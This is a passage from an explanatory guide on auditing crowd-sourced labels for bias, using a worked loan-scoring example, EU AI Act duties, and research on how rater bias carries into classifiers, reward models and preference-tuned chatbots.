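The outcomes also cover only people who got a loan. If the lender's staff used to demand stronger finances from group A, the group A members who got loans were unusually safe borrowers, and the crowd's error rates could be quite different for people who didn't get loans.

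### Step 4: compare similar people where no outcomes exist

Nobody knows whether the 800 refused applicants would have repaid. The crowd called 51 percent of those in group A risky and 35 percent of those in group B, but far more people in group A had missed two or more payments. Among people with the same number of missed payments, the gap between group A and group B is 5 points (20 against 15 percent, 40 against 35, and 70 against 65). The other 11 points come from the difference in payment records.

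The remaining 5 points have a margin of error of about 7, so they could be due to chance. The labels neither pass nor clearly fail this check. More raters per application wouldn't narrow the margin much, because it depends mainly on the number of applicants.

The result depends heavily on which facts the lender counts as relevant. The category "two or more" missed payments puts someone who missed two with someone who missed ten. If people who missed ten are more common in group A, some of the gap is a real difference in finances. The lender can also make the opposite mistake and match people on too many facts. If it counted neighbourhood as relevant and the groups live in different places, it would compare only people from the same streets, and the result would not show any prejudice against those streets. The lender should therefore choose the facts before looking at the labels and write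 down why each one bears on repayment.

### Step 5: measure agreement within and across groups of raters

A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement/disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. In the loan data, 40 percent of individual answers are "risky", so two answers picked at random disagree 48 percent of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Two raters from the same group who judge the same applicant disagree 30 percent of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.38 (1 − 0.30/0.48). Two raters from different groups disagree 36 percent of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.25.

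Both groups of raters call 40 percent of applicants risky, so comparing their averages would have shown no difference. But they pick different applicants, so the labels depend partly on who signed up to rate. The lender should look at the applications on which the two groups differ most and find out which facts they read differently. It also needs enough ratings from group A, which has only 50 of the 200 raters, because many applications have one rater from that group or none.

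High agreement would not have shown that the labels were unbiased, because raters who all distrust the same neighbourhood agree perfectly. Comparing raters with one another has the same weakness. In their fact-checking study, Draws and colleagues also measured how far each rater was from the average of the others, but across all the raters of a statement those differences always add up to zero. They can show that one rater is unusual, but only the comparison with the professional fact-checkers could show that the whole crowd leaned towards "true".

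Developers can also raise agreement by dropping hard cases. In a trial of their checklist, Draws and colleagues asked 109 people which side web pages took on zoos and social networks. Alpha was only 0.21, and raters' own opinions correlated with their ratings. The researchers then dropped ambiguous pages, admitted only workers with excellent records and covered nine topics. Alpha rose to 0.79, and the correlation with raters' opinions disappeared.

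That is an improvement in the data, but the researchers made several changes at once, so it's unclear which one worked. The second round also had only 56 raters, which gave it at most about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation as large as the first one. And a lender can't drop its ambiguous applicants, because its model will have to score people like them.

### Step 6: change the page and repeat

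The lender now tries to find out what on the page causes the gap. It has new raters judge the 995 borrowers who repaid, with five raters for each borrower, using several versions of the page.

| Version | A, repaid but labelled risky | B, repaid but labelled risky | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| Same page, new raters | 29% | 20% | 9 |
| Neighbourhood hidden | 25% | 20% | 5 |
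| Names and neighbourhood hidden | 22% | 20% | 2 |

The repeat with an unchanged page shows how much the gap moves when only the raters change, so the lender should compare the other versions with it. If about 15 percent of labels flip between any two versions, chance alone is unlikely to change the gap by more than about 5 points. Hiding only the neighbourhood reduces the gap by 4 points, which suggests an effect but could be chance. Hiding both names and neighbourhoods reduces it by 7, which is good evidence that together they cause most of the gap.

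Neighbourhood is a hidden proxy here, meaning a fact that helps predict the applicant's group. The paired-profile test could not detect its effect because both versions of an application had the same address. To look for other proxies, the lender can ask raters to guess the applicant's group with the name hidden, or check how well a simple statistical model predicts group from the remaining facts. The lender should remove a fact that predicts group and adds little about repayment, but one that also predicts default, as missed payments might, may be worth keeping.

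The lender can also test the effects of wording and feedback. Asking "Will this person repay?" should produce the opposite of the original answers. If it doesn't, the labels depend partly on the question's wording. The crowd called 31 percent of borrowers risky when 17 percent defaulted, so the lender could add practice cases with known outcomes and see whether the overestimate shrinks.

Raters' own state may affect how they label the same material. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a framework for auditing training data made by people who choose the better of two chatbot answers. They suspect that long exposure to distressing material makes raters favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional comfort. If a fifth of the choices come from people under strain, and strain shifts those choices by 15 points, the whole data set shifts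 by 3 points, however many raters there are.

Shared working conditions would also make raters' errors more alike. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters working in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between colleagues, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

This is a hypothesis, and the paper has no data from raters. Its detailed test protocol uses 200 prompts to measure the emotional style of finished chatbots, and can't show that raters' strain caused that style. Its list of warning signs in the labels is more useful for this audit, and includes answers that drift during a session and many raters shifting at the same moment, for example after new instructions. Stable answers would count against the hypothesis. The lender can easily check for drift by showing applications in random order and comparing each rater's first ten answers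 with the last ten, separately for groups A and B. If the gap between the groups widens as raters tire, that is a reason to give each rater fewer applications.

### Step 7: ask a separate panel

The checks so far rely on the lender's own ideas about what might go wrong, and a panel can notice what the lender missed. Suppose the lender recruits 12 people, including loan officers, debt advisers and people from both groups who have applied for loans. They review 120 applications: 40 chosen at random, 40 on which the crowd split three to two, and 40 whose labels changed between versions of the page. Each member answers alone and gives a reason before seeing the crowd's label, so that the label doesn't influence the answer. The members then discuss the cases on which they differ from the crowd.

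Panel members from group A notice that the crowd often marked down people who were borrowing to support relatives abroad. The crowd seems to have read this as a sign of trouble, but the members say many of their families plan for this expense. The lender can check its own records to see whether these borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar finances. If they did not, the raters were using a stereotype, and the lender should replace the free-text reason with a broad category.

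A panel this small can't measure how often the labels are wrong. Even if all 120 applications were a random sample, the margin of error would be about 9 points. The panel's members may also share the crowd's assumptions or stand to benefit from easier loans. Their reasons matter more than their vote, because other people can check a reason. One member's objection can be enough to stop the project if it shows that the page misleads raters or that the planned use is illegal.

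### Step 8: use, correct, re-collect or abandon

The lender should not use these labels as they are, because they failed the paired-profile test and the comparison of error rates. The lender knows two likely causes of these failures.

Correcting the labels with an algorithm such as FairCrowd would change those of applicants with close votes, who may not be the ones raters misjudged because of a name or an address. Correction makes more sense when nobody can collect new ratings and the developer has reliable outcomes to check the corrected labels against.

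Collecting the labels again is better here, because the page shown to raters caused the problem. The lender would hide names and neighbourhoods, simplify the reason for borrowing, and recruit equal numbers of raters from each group. It would then have to repeat the audit on the new labels, because the version in the last row of the step 6 table was the best of several, and part of its advantage may be luck. With names hidden, a paired-profile test has nothing left to vary, so the lender would have to rely more on the other checks.

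The lender should also consider replacing the crowd labels for the 1,200 borrowers with their repayment records, which are a better target. The crowd judged 74 percent of these borrowers correctly, while predicting that everyone would repay would have been correct for 83 percent. The labels contain some information, because 35 percent of the borrowers called risky defaulted, twice the overall rate. But refusing all of them would have turned away 239 people who repaid to avoid 128 defaults. The lender might then need crowd labels only for the people it refused. If the new labels for those people also fail, the lender should not use them.

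### What EU law requires

The European Union will legally require parts of this audit. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring that can deny someone a loan and software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk uses of AI. It also lists predicting individual criminal offences among the practices banned since February 2025, so anyone planning a tool like COMPAS for Europe needs legal advice before collecting labels.

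The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out what developers of high-risk systems that learn from data must do with training, validation and testing data. Their duties cover labelling and aggregation, and they must state what they assume the data measure. They must examine the data for biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The article sets no numerical limit on bias and mentions no particular test.

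These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring, hiring and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first date from 2 August 2026 and the second from 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

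An audit by race needs data about race, which EU privacy law restricts. The 2026 regulation added Article 4a, which lets developers use such data to detect and correct bias when it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. A paired-profile test on invented applicants avoids much of this problem, but comparing error rates requires knowing which groups real people belong to, and step 5 requires knowing the same about the raters.

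Developers still have little official guidance on how to carry out the examination. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published. The others are still in development.

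## Training on crowd labels and testing the model

Training adjusts a model until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The labels do not record why a rater gave an answer, so the model can use any fact that predicts the raters' answers, even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. If raters distrust a neighbourhood, the model learns to rate people who live there less favourably. If the developer removes the address, the model can use other facts that correlate with it, such as the applicant's bank branch.

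### How a tendency becomes a rule

Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical finances. Half live in neighbourhood X and half in Y, and 45 people in each will default. The crowd labels 55 people in X and 45 in Y "risky". A model that classifies applicants as "risky" or "safe" using only their finances and neighbourhood has to classify everyone in X the same way. Classifying them all as safe would contradict 55 of the crowd's labels, and classifying them all as risky would contradict 45, so the model trained on those labels classifies them all as risky. For the same reason, it classifies everyone in Y as safe. The crowd's 10-point gap between the neighbourhoods becomes a 100-point gap.

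| Model | Matches the crowd's labels | Matches who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Uses neighbourhood | 55% | 50% |
| Calls everyone safe | 50% | 55% |

If a developer tests both models on more labels from the same crowd, the model that uses neighbourhood will score higher because it reproduces the crowd's bias, and the developer will choose it.

A model that gives probabilities keeps the gap without enlarging it. If the crowd labels a share q of similar people risky and the model's probability for them is f, a common training penalty is:

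average penalty = −q × ln f − (1 − q) × ln(1 − f)

This is smallest when f equals q, so the model gives 55 percent for X and 45 percent for Y. But if the lender then refuses everyone above 50 percent, the gap is back to 100 points.

Careless mistakes do much less harm than shared bias. If nearly all applicants of a certain kind repay and raters mislabel a third of them at random, most of the labels are still right, and a model with enough data can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Training doesn't remove shared bias, just as averaging doesn't, because the raters' errors lean in the same direction and so don't cancel out.

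### Models trained on the defendants' labels

Lazier and colleagues measured how much worse models performed when trained on the labels from Dressel and Farid's raters. They used half of the 1,000 defendants for training and half for testing, and repeated this with ten different splits. They trained one model on the recorded outcomes and others on the crowd labels, then tested all of them against the recorded outcomes. The models were of two kinds: logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

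| Rule that combined the raters' answers | Accuracy lost, logistic regression | Accuracy lost, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.6 points | 6.0 points |
| Dawid-Skene | 2.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Learning from Crowds | 2.9 points | 7.5 points |

Dawid-Skene and Learning from Crowds produced slightly more accurate labels than majority vote, but the models trained on those labels were no better. The random forest may have lost more accuracy because it can fit peculiarities in the labels more closely. The crowd-trained models also had wider gaps between groups, by 4 to 6 points for demographic parity and 5 to 8 for equalized odds. Taken literally, the paper's formula would reverse the sign of these figures, but its text is clear that the crowd-trained models were less fair. On the toxic comments, training on crowd labels lowered accuracy by 4.0 to 6.2 points.

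The comparison favours the models trained on outcomes, because they were trained and tested on arrests. It shows what a developer loses by using a crowd to predict arrests, but not which model predicts actual offending better.

Lazier and colleagues also tried two standard methods for making a model fairer. Prejudice Remover adds a training penalty when predictions depend on group. Exponentiated Gradient retrains the model repeatedly, reweighting the cases each time, until the gap between groups in its predictions is within a limit. Prejudice Remover generally kept more accuracy than Exponentiated Gradient. FairTD, which corrects the raters' answers before training starts, often did as well or better, even under strict limits. These results suggest that it is better to correct the labels first, but the paper's abstract overstates them when it calls conventional fairness methods ineffective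 against biased labels.

### When more data makes a model less fair

Fairness methods that compare error rates usually count a prediction as an error when it disagrees with the label, so biased labels can distort the comparison. Suppose 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men are qualified for a job, but biased labels mark only 10 of the women as qualified. A model that rejects every woman matches 90 percent of the women's labels, although it is right about only 70 percent of the women. If it is right about 80 percent of the men, whose labels are correct, it appears 10 percentage points more accurate for women but is actually 10 points less accurate for them. A program that collects more data on whichever group the model serves worse would then collect it on men.

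Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, showed this happening with active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people label next. They tested five ways of choosing cases, three of them designed to reduce unfairness. One experiment used US census records, in which about a third of the men but only a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000 a year. They treated income as a flawed measure of what people deserve to earn, and simulated corrected labels by switching randomly chosen women's labels from "no" to "yes" until the same share of women and men had a "yes".

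The programs started with ten labelled people and added one at a time, up to 200. With a method called Fair Active Learning, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed when measured against the original labels but widened when measured against the corrected ones, with lower accuracy for women. Of the five methods, the one that looked fairest on the original labels was the least fair on the corrected ones.

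The same reversals appeared with 1,471 tweets that 170 Mechanical Turk workers had rated for offensive language. The tests were deliberately harsh. For each tweet, Li and colleagues kept only the most biased rater's answer, and they took the correct labels from another crowd that had been told to consider context. An ordinary majority vote would probably mislead a developer less. The researchers conclude that more data cannot repair labels that are wrong in a consistent direction, not that more data is bad.

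### Offensive language and dialect

Labels for offensive language are the best-known case of raters' bias passing into a model. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied widely used collections of labelled tweets. They found that models trained on these tweets were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English or by someone who identified as African American, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of such systems. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five data sets, and every classifier predicted abuse more often in African American English than in Standard American English.

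An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives stronger evidence of rater bias than the higher rate alone, which could mean that the tweets really were more offensive. Telling people a tweet's likely dialect made them significantly less likely to call the same text offensive. Some may have been trying not to appear prejudiced, as Mallari and colleagues suspected of their raters. But the dialect is also relevant information, since a word that is insulting from an outsider can be ordinary among people who have reclaimed it.

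*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2021) found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, raters' race made no difference to how they rated African American English. Recruiting more Black raters may therefore not remove the bias against the dialect, although recruiting people who know the dialect might help.

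Raters are not the only possible source of bias. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites false positive rates as high as 46 percent for African American English, but notes that a model could exaggerate the link between dialect and abuse even if every label were correct. Similarly, if most training comments that mention a minority are abusive, the model may treat any mention of that minority as a sign of abuse.

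### Street safety

Place Pulse, an online game that started in 2011, shows people two street photographs and asks questions such as "Which place looks safer?" *Are Safer Looking Neighborhoods More Lively?* (2016) explains how the choices are turned into scores with TrueSkill, a method for ranking players in competitive games. Each photograph is treated as a player, and each choice counts as a win for the chosen photograph. The first version of Place Pulse had 4,109 images from New York, Boston, Linz and Salzburg. The second covered 56 cities and, according to *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* (2025), had more than 110,000 images and participants from 162 countries.

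*Urban Safety Perception Assessments via Integrating Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) describes Streetscore, a model that researchers then trained to predict a street's safety score from its image. It can score streets that no player has seen. It predicts how safe a street looks to strangers, which may not match how much crime happens there. If an insurer used the scores to measure danger, residents of shabby but safe streets would pay higher premiums because players thought such streets looked unsafe.

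A single score also hides differences among the players. For example, *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* reports that women generally see low-scoring scenes as less safe than men do. Replacing the crowd with a newer model still leaves open whose perceptions the score should represent. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) found that models that handle both text and images can predict perceptions of safety but contain demographic assumptions of their own.

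### From choices between answers to a tuned model

Probably the largest use of raters today is in training chatbots and image generators. A rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each output a score, and then tune the main model to produce outputs that score highly. The usual formula is:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

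If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A 73 percent of the time. If two answers are equally good but one ends with a woman's name, and raters pick that one 73 percent of the time, the formula can fit their choices only by adding a full point for the name.

Tuning can then magnify the preference. Developers limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and a number β sets the strength of that limit. If b is the extra score for a feature, the best solution to the tuning problem is:

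new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(b/β)

Suppose the model originally used a woman's name half the time, and b is 1. If β is 1, the trained model uses one 73 percent of the time, like the raters. If β is 0.5, the share is 88 percent, and if β is 0.25, it is 98 percent. Lowering β below 1 loosens the limit and makes the model favor women's names more strongly than the raters do.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested this with a bias they had planted. They added signatures to chatbot answers and simulated 60 raters who, on average, favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which tunes a model on the raters' choices without a separate reward model. After tuning, the smaller of their two main models signed with a woman's name 96 percent of the time, up from 50 percent. Its use of names common among Black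 Americans rose from 52 to 99 percent, even though a third of the simulated raters leaned the other way.

### Following real preferences into a video model

*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) traced gender through the whole process, using real raters' choices between images from two collections, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. When one image showed a man and the other a woman, raters in HPDv2 favoured men for 18 of 26 activities, and those in Pick-a-Pic favoured women for 11 of 18. The second result is weak, because chance alone would put women ahead in 11 or more of 18 activities about one time in four. The images could also have differed in quality, so neither result isolates the effect of gender.

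The reward models trained on these collections nevertheless leaned the same way as the data. Both started from CLIP, a model that matches images with text and that slightly favoured women. Training on HPDv2 moved the scores strongly towards men, and training on Pick-a-Pic moved them slightly further towards women. The researchers then tuned a video generator with each reward model and asked for videos of a "person" doing 42 activities, naming the person's ethnicity but not their gender. Their scores translate into these shares:

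| Video model | People shown as men |
|---|---|
| Before tuning | 90% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.0 (trained on HPDv2) | 96% |
| Tuned with PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic) | 69% |
| Tuned with HPSv2.1 (trained on unreleased data) | 61% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to favour men | 98% |
| Tuned with a reward model built to favour women | 65% |

The model favored men before tuning, and PickScore reduced their share from 90 percent to 69 percent. Someone who tested only the tuned model might blame the raters for the remaining skew. Cai and colleagues did not build a neutral reward model because a reward that ignores gender makes b zero in the formula above, which would leave the share of men at 90 percent. Their alternative was to add an opposite bias, which leaves the developer to decide how much to add.

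### What reward models favour

Average bias scores for reward models can be badly misleading. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, gave reward models pairs of sentences, one that fitted a stereotype and one that contradicted it. One popular model, Skywork-8B, looked almost perfectly neutral overall:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Stereotype scored higher |
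|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 64% |
| Profession | 827 | 58% |
| Race | 976 | 43% |
| Religion | 78 | 40% |
| All | 2,123 | 51% |

The religion figure could be due to chance, because there were so few pairs. But the general pattern held across a larger set of 16 reward models. Twelve significantly favoured gender stereotypes, and none favoured the opposite.

Different tests of the same bias also gave different results. ArmoRM-8B scored sentences about equally when only the pronoun changed between "he" and "she", yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. Another model, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes partly by giving higher scores to irrelevant sentences, which it ranked above relevant but stereotypical ones 56 percent of the time. Tuning a chatbot on those scores could reduce stereotyping but make the answers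 worse.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used software to translate text into African American English and tested 17 reward models on it. The models were on average 4 points less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred, and all 17 gave higher scores to the original versions. But on pairs written by people, nine models scored the African American English version higher, six scored the other version higher, and two showed no clear difference. People who checked part of the software's output had rated it only moderately natural, so the lower scores for translated text may reflect awkward writing as well as dialect. The human-written pairs had no prompt, which makes their scores harder to interpret too.

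Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, examined whose opinions reward models reflect. For each question in a set of American opinion surveys, Elle converted a model's scores for the possible answers into percentages and compared them with people's answers. The seven models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they were similar in which groups they matched more or less closely. They were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group hardly helped it match that group's answers.

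This ranking does not show that those groups supplied the preference labels. A model whose scores barely distinguish between answers will produce nearly even percentages, so it will match any group whose members disagree. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may behave differently.

### Which biases come from the raters

A reward model usually starts as a language model that has learned from a vast amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, showed that some of a reward model's preferences come from this stage. They had reward models score every word in the vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two of these models on the same human preferences, one starting from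 Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

The same contrast appeared across ten reward models and in the language models they started from. It persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, so differences between raters cannot explain it. Ghazaryan and Dönmez similarly found that the family of the starting model was a better predictor than rank on a standard benchmark of how well a reward model avoided racial and religious stereotypes.

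To find the source of a bias, a developer has to change one stage and keep the others fixed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference points to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raters know | The text they judge | Raters | Dialect information made ratings less harsh |
| The preference data | The starting model | The data | HPDv2 moved scores towards men, Pick-a-Pic slightly towards women |
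| The starting model | The preference data | Pretraining | "Love" or "Freedom" |
| Tuning, before and after | The video generator | Tuning | The share of men went from 90% to 96% or 69% |

Bias in preference data can also come from sources other than the raters. If an image generator draws men better than women, fair raters will choose more pictures of men. Some collections, such as UltraFeedback, record an AI model's judgements instead of people's. Labels can be biased even when no rater is involved. Li and colleagues describe an American health programme whose algorithm used patients' past costs as a measure of their medical needs. Black patients had less access to care and so had lower costs than equally ill white patients, which led the algorithm to give priority to white patients over sicker Black patients.

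### Subtracting a bias the developer has named

Ferrara and colleagues' method, bias-adjusted DPO, tries to keep raters' bias out of the tuned model. The developer names a feature, such as a woman's name in the signature, and the program adds a bias term θ for each rater:

perceived score = quality + θ (if the answer has the feature)

The program estimates quality and θ together, but only quality affects the tuned model. When a rater picks an answer with the favoured feature, the θ term accounts for part of that choice, so the model learns less from it than from a choice that goes against the rater's bias.

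In the planted test, the adjusted version removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift that ordinary DPO had caused, with no loss of quality as measured by a separate reward model. A method designed for disagreement between groups of raters removed only 4 to 18 percent, because a bias that every group shares produces no disagreement. Ferrara and colleagues also used 30,847 judgements by real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary DPO made one model's answers 96 tokens (short pieces of text) longer, and the adjusted version removed about half of that increase.

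The method cannot determine what counts as bias. Suppose raters pick the answer with a woman's name 73 percent of the time. The name might add one point of bias and no quality, one point of quality and no bias, or half a point of each. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes cannot distinguish them. Ferrara and colleagues prove that we can infer from votes how raters' biases differ, but not the average bias they share, which is the part that reaches the tuned model.

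A signature seems obviously irrelevant to quality, because a name does not make advice better. Length is harder to judge, since a longer answer is sometimes more complete. The developer has to choose a reference point, either the rate at which the model showed the feature before tuning or a target such as 50 percent. Keeping the earlier rate also keeps any bias the model already had. The method would have returned Cai and colleagues' video generator to 90 percent men unless someone had set a different target.

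A developer also has to name the feature in advance, because the method leaves any unnamed bias in place. Nobody has yet tested the method on real raters' bias about race or gender. Ferrara and colleagues knew of no public preference data that both identified the raters and contained markers of race or gender, so they planted the bias themselves.

### Testing the trained model

A model can still be biased when its labels pass the audit, because training can enlarge a small gap between groups and pretraining can add a new one. Suppose the lender from the audit trains one model on the original crowd labels and another on new labels collected with names and neighbourhoods hidden from the raters. It keeps 400 borrowers out of both training sets, 200 from each group. It has these borrowers' repayment records, and the raters never learned those outcomes through feedback or a bonus.

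| | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original crowd's labels | 85% | 78% |
| Matches repayment records | 73% | 76% |
| False positive rate, group A | 30% | 21% |
| False positive rate, group B | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, group A | 35% | 38% |
| False negative rate, group B | 40% | 40% |

A test on the original crowd's labels would have selected the worse model. The second model's improvement for group A is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 160 people in group A who repaid, 20 received a false warning only from the first model and 6 only from the second. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur about one time in 100. But like the crowd in the audit, both models are less accurate than predicting that everyone will repay, so the lender still needs a reason to use either one.

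A paired-profile test costs the lender much less to run on a model than on raters, because a fixed scoring model normally gives the same answer to the same input and there is no variation between raters to average out. If the model never sees names, the lender has to vary facts that correlate with group membership, such as neighbourhood. For models that read text, research on dialect and stereotypes suggests using human-written pairs, reporting each group separately, and trying several prompt wordings. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's pronoun test, adding an explicit instruction changed 9 to 32 percent of the models' choices.

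An independent panel is most useful where outcomes are missing, as with refused loan applicants or judgements of which of two chatbot answers is better. The lender can run the panel as in the label audit, but give it the cases on which its two models disagree. The members' reasons will show what the new labels changed. The panel also needs some cases chosen at random, because both models may make the same mistake.

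Comparing the two models shows how much of the gap came from the labels, provided that both models use the same cases, facts about each person, software and starting model. The lender should train each version several times, since results can vary between runs. Here the gap in false positive rates fell from 10 points to about 1, so the original labels caused most of it. If the gap had stayed at 10 points, a third set of labels would probably have been a waste of money, and the lender should have looked instead at the facts it gives the model.
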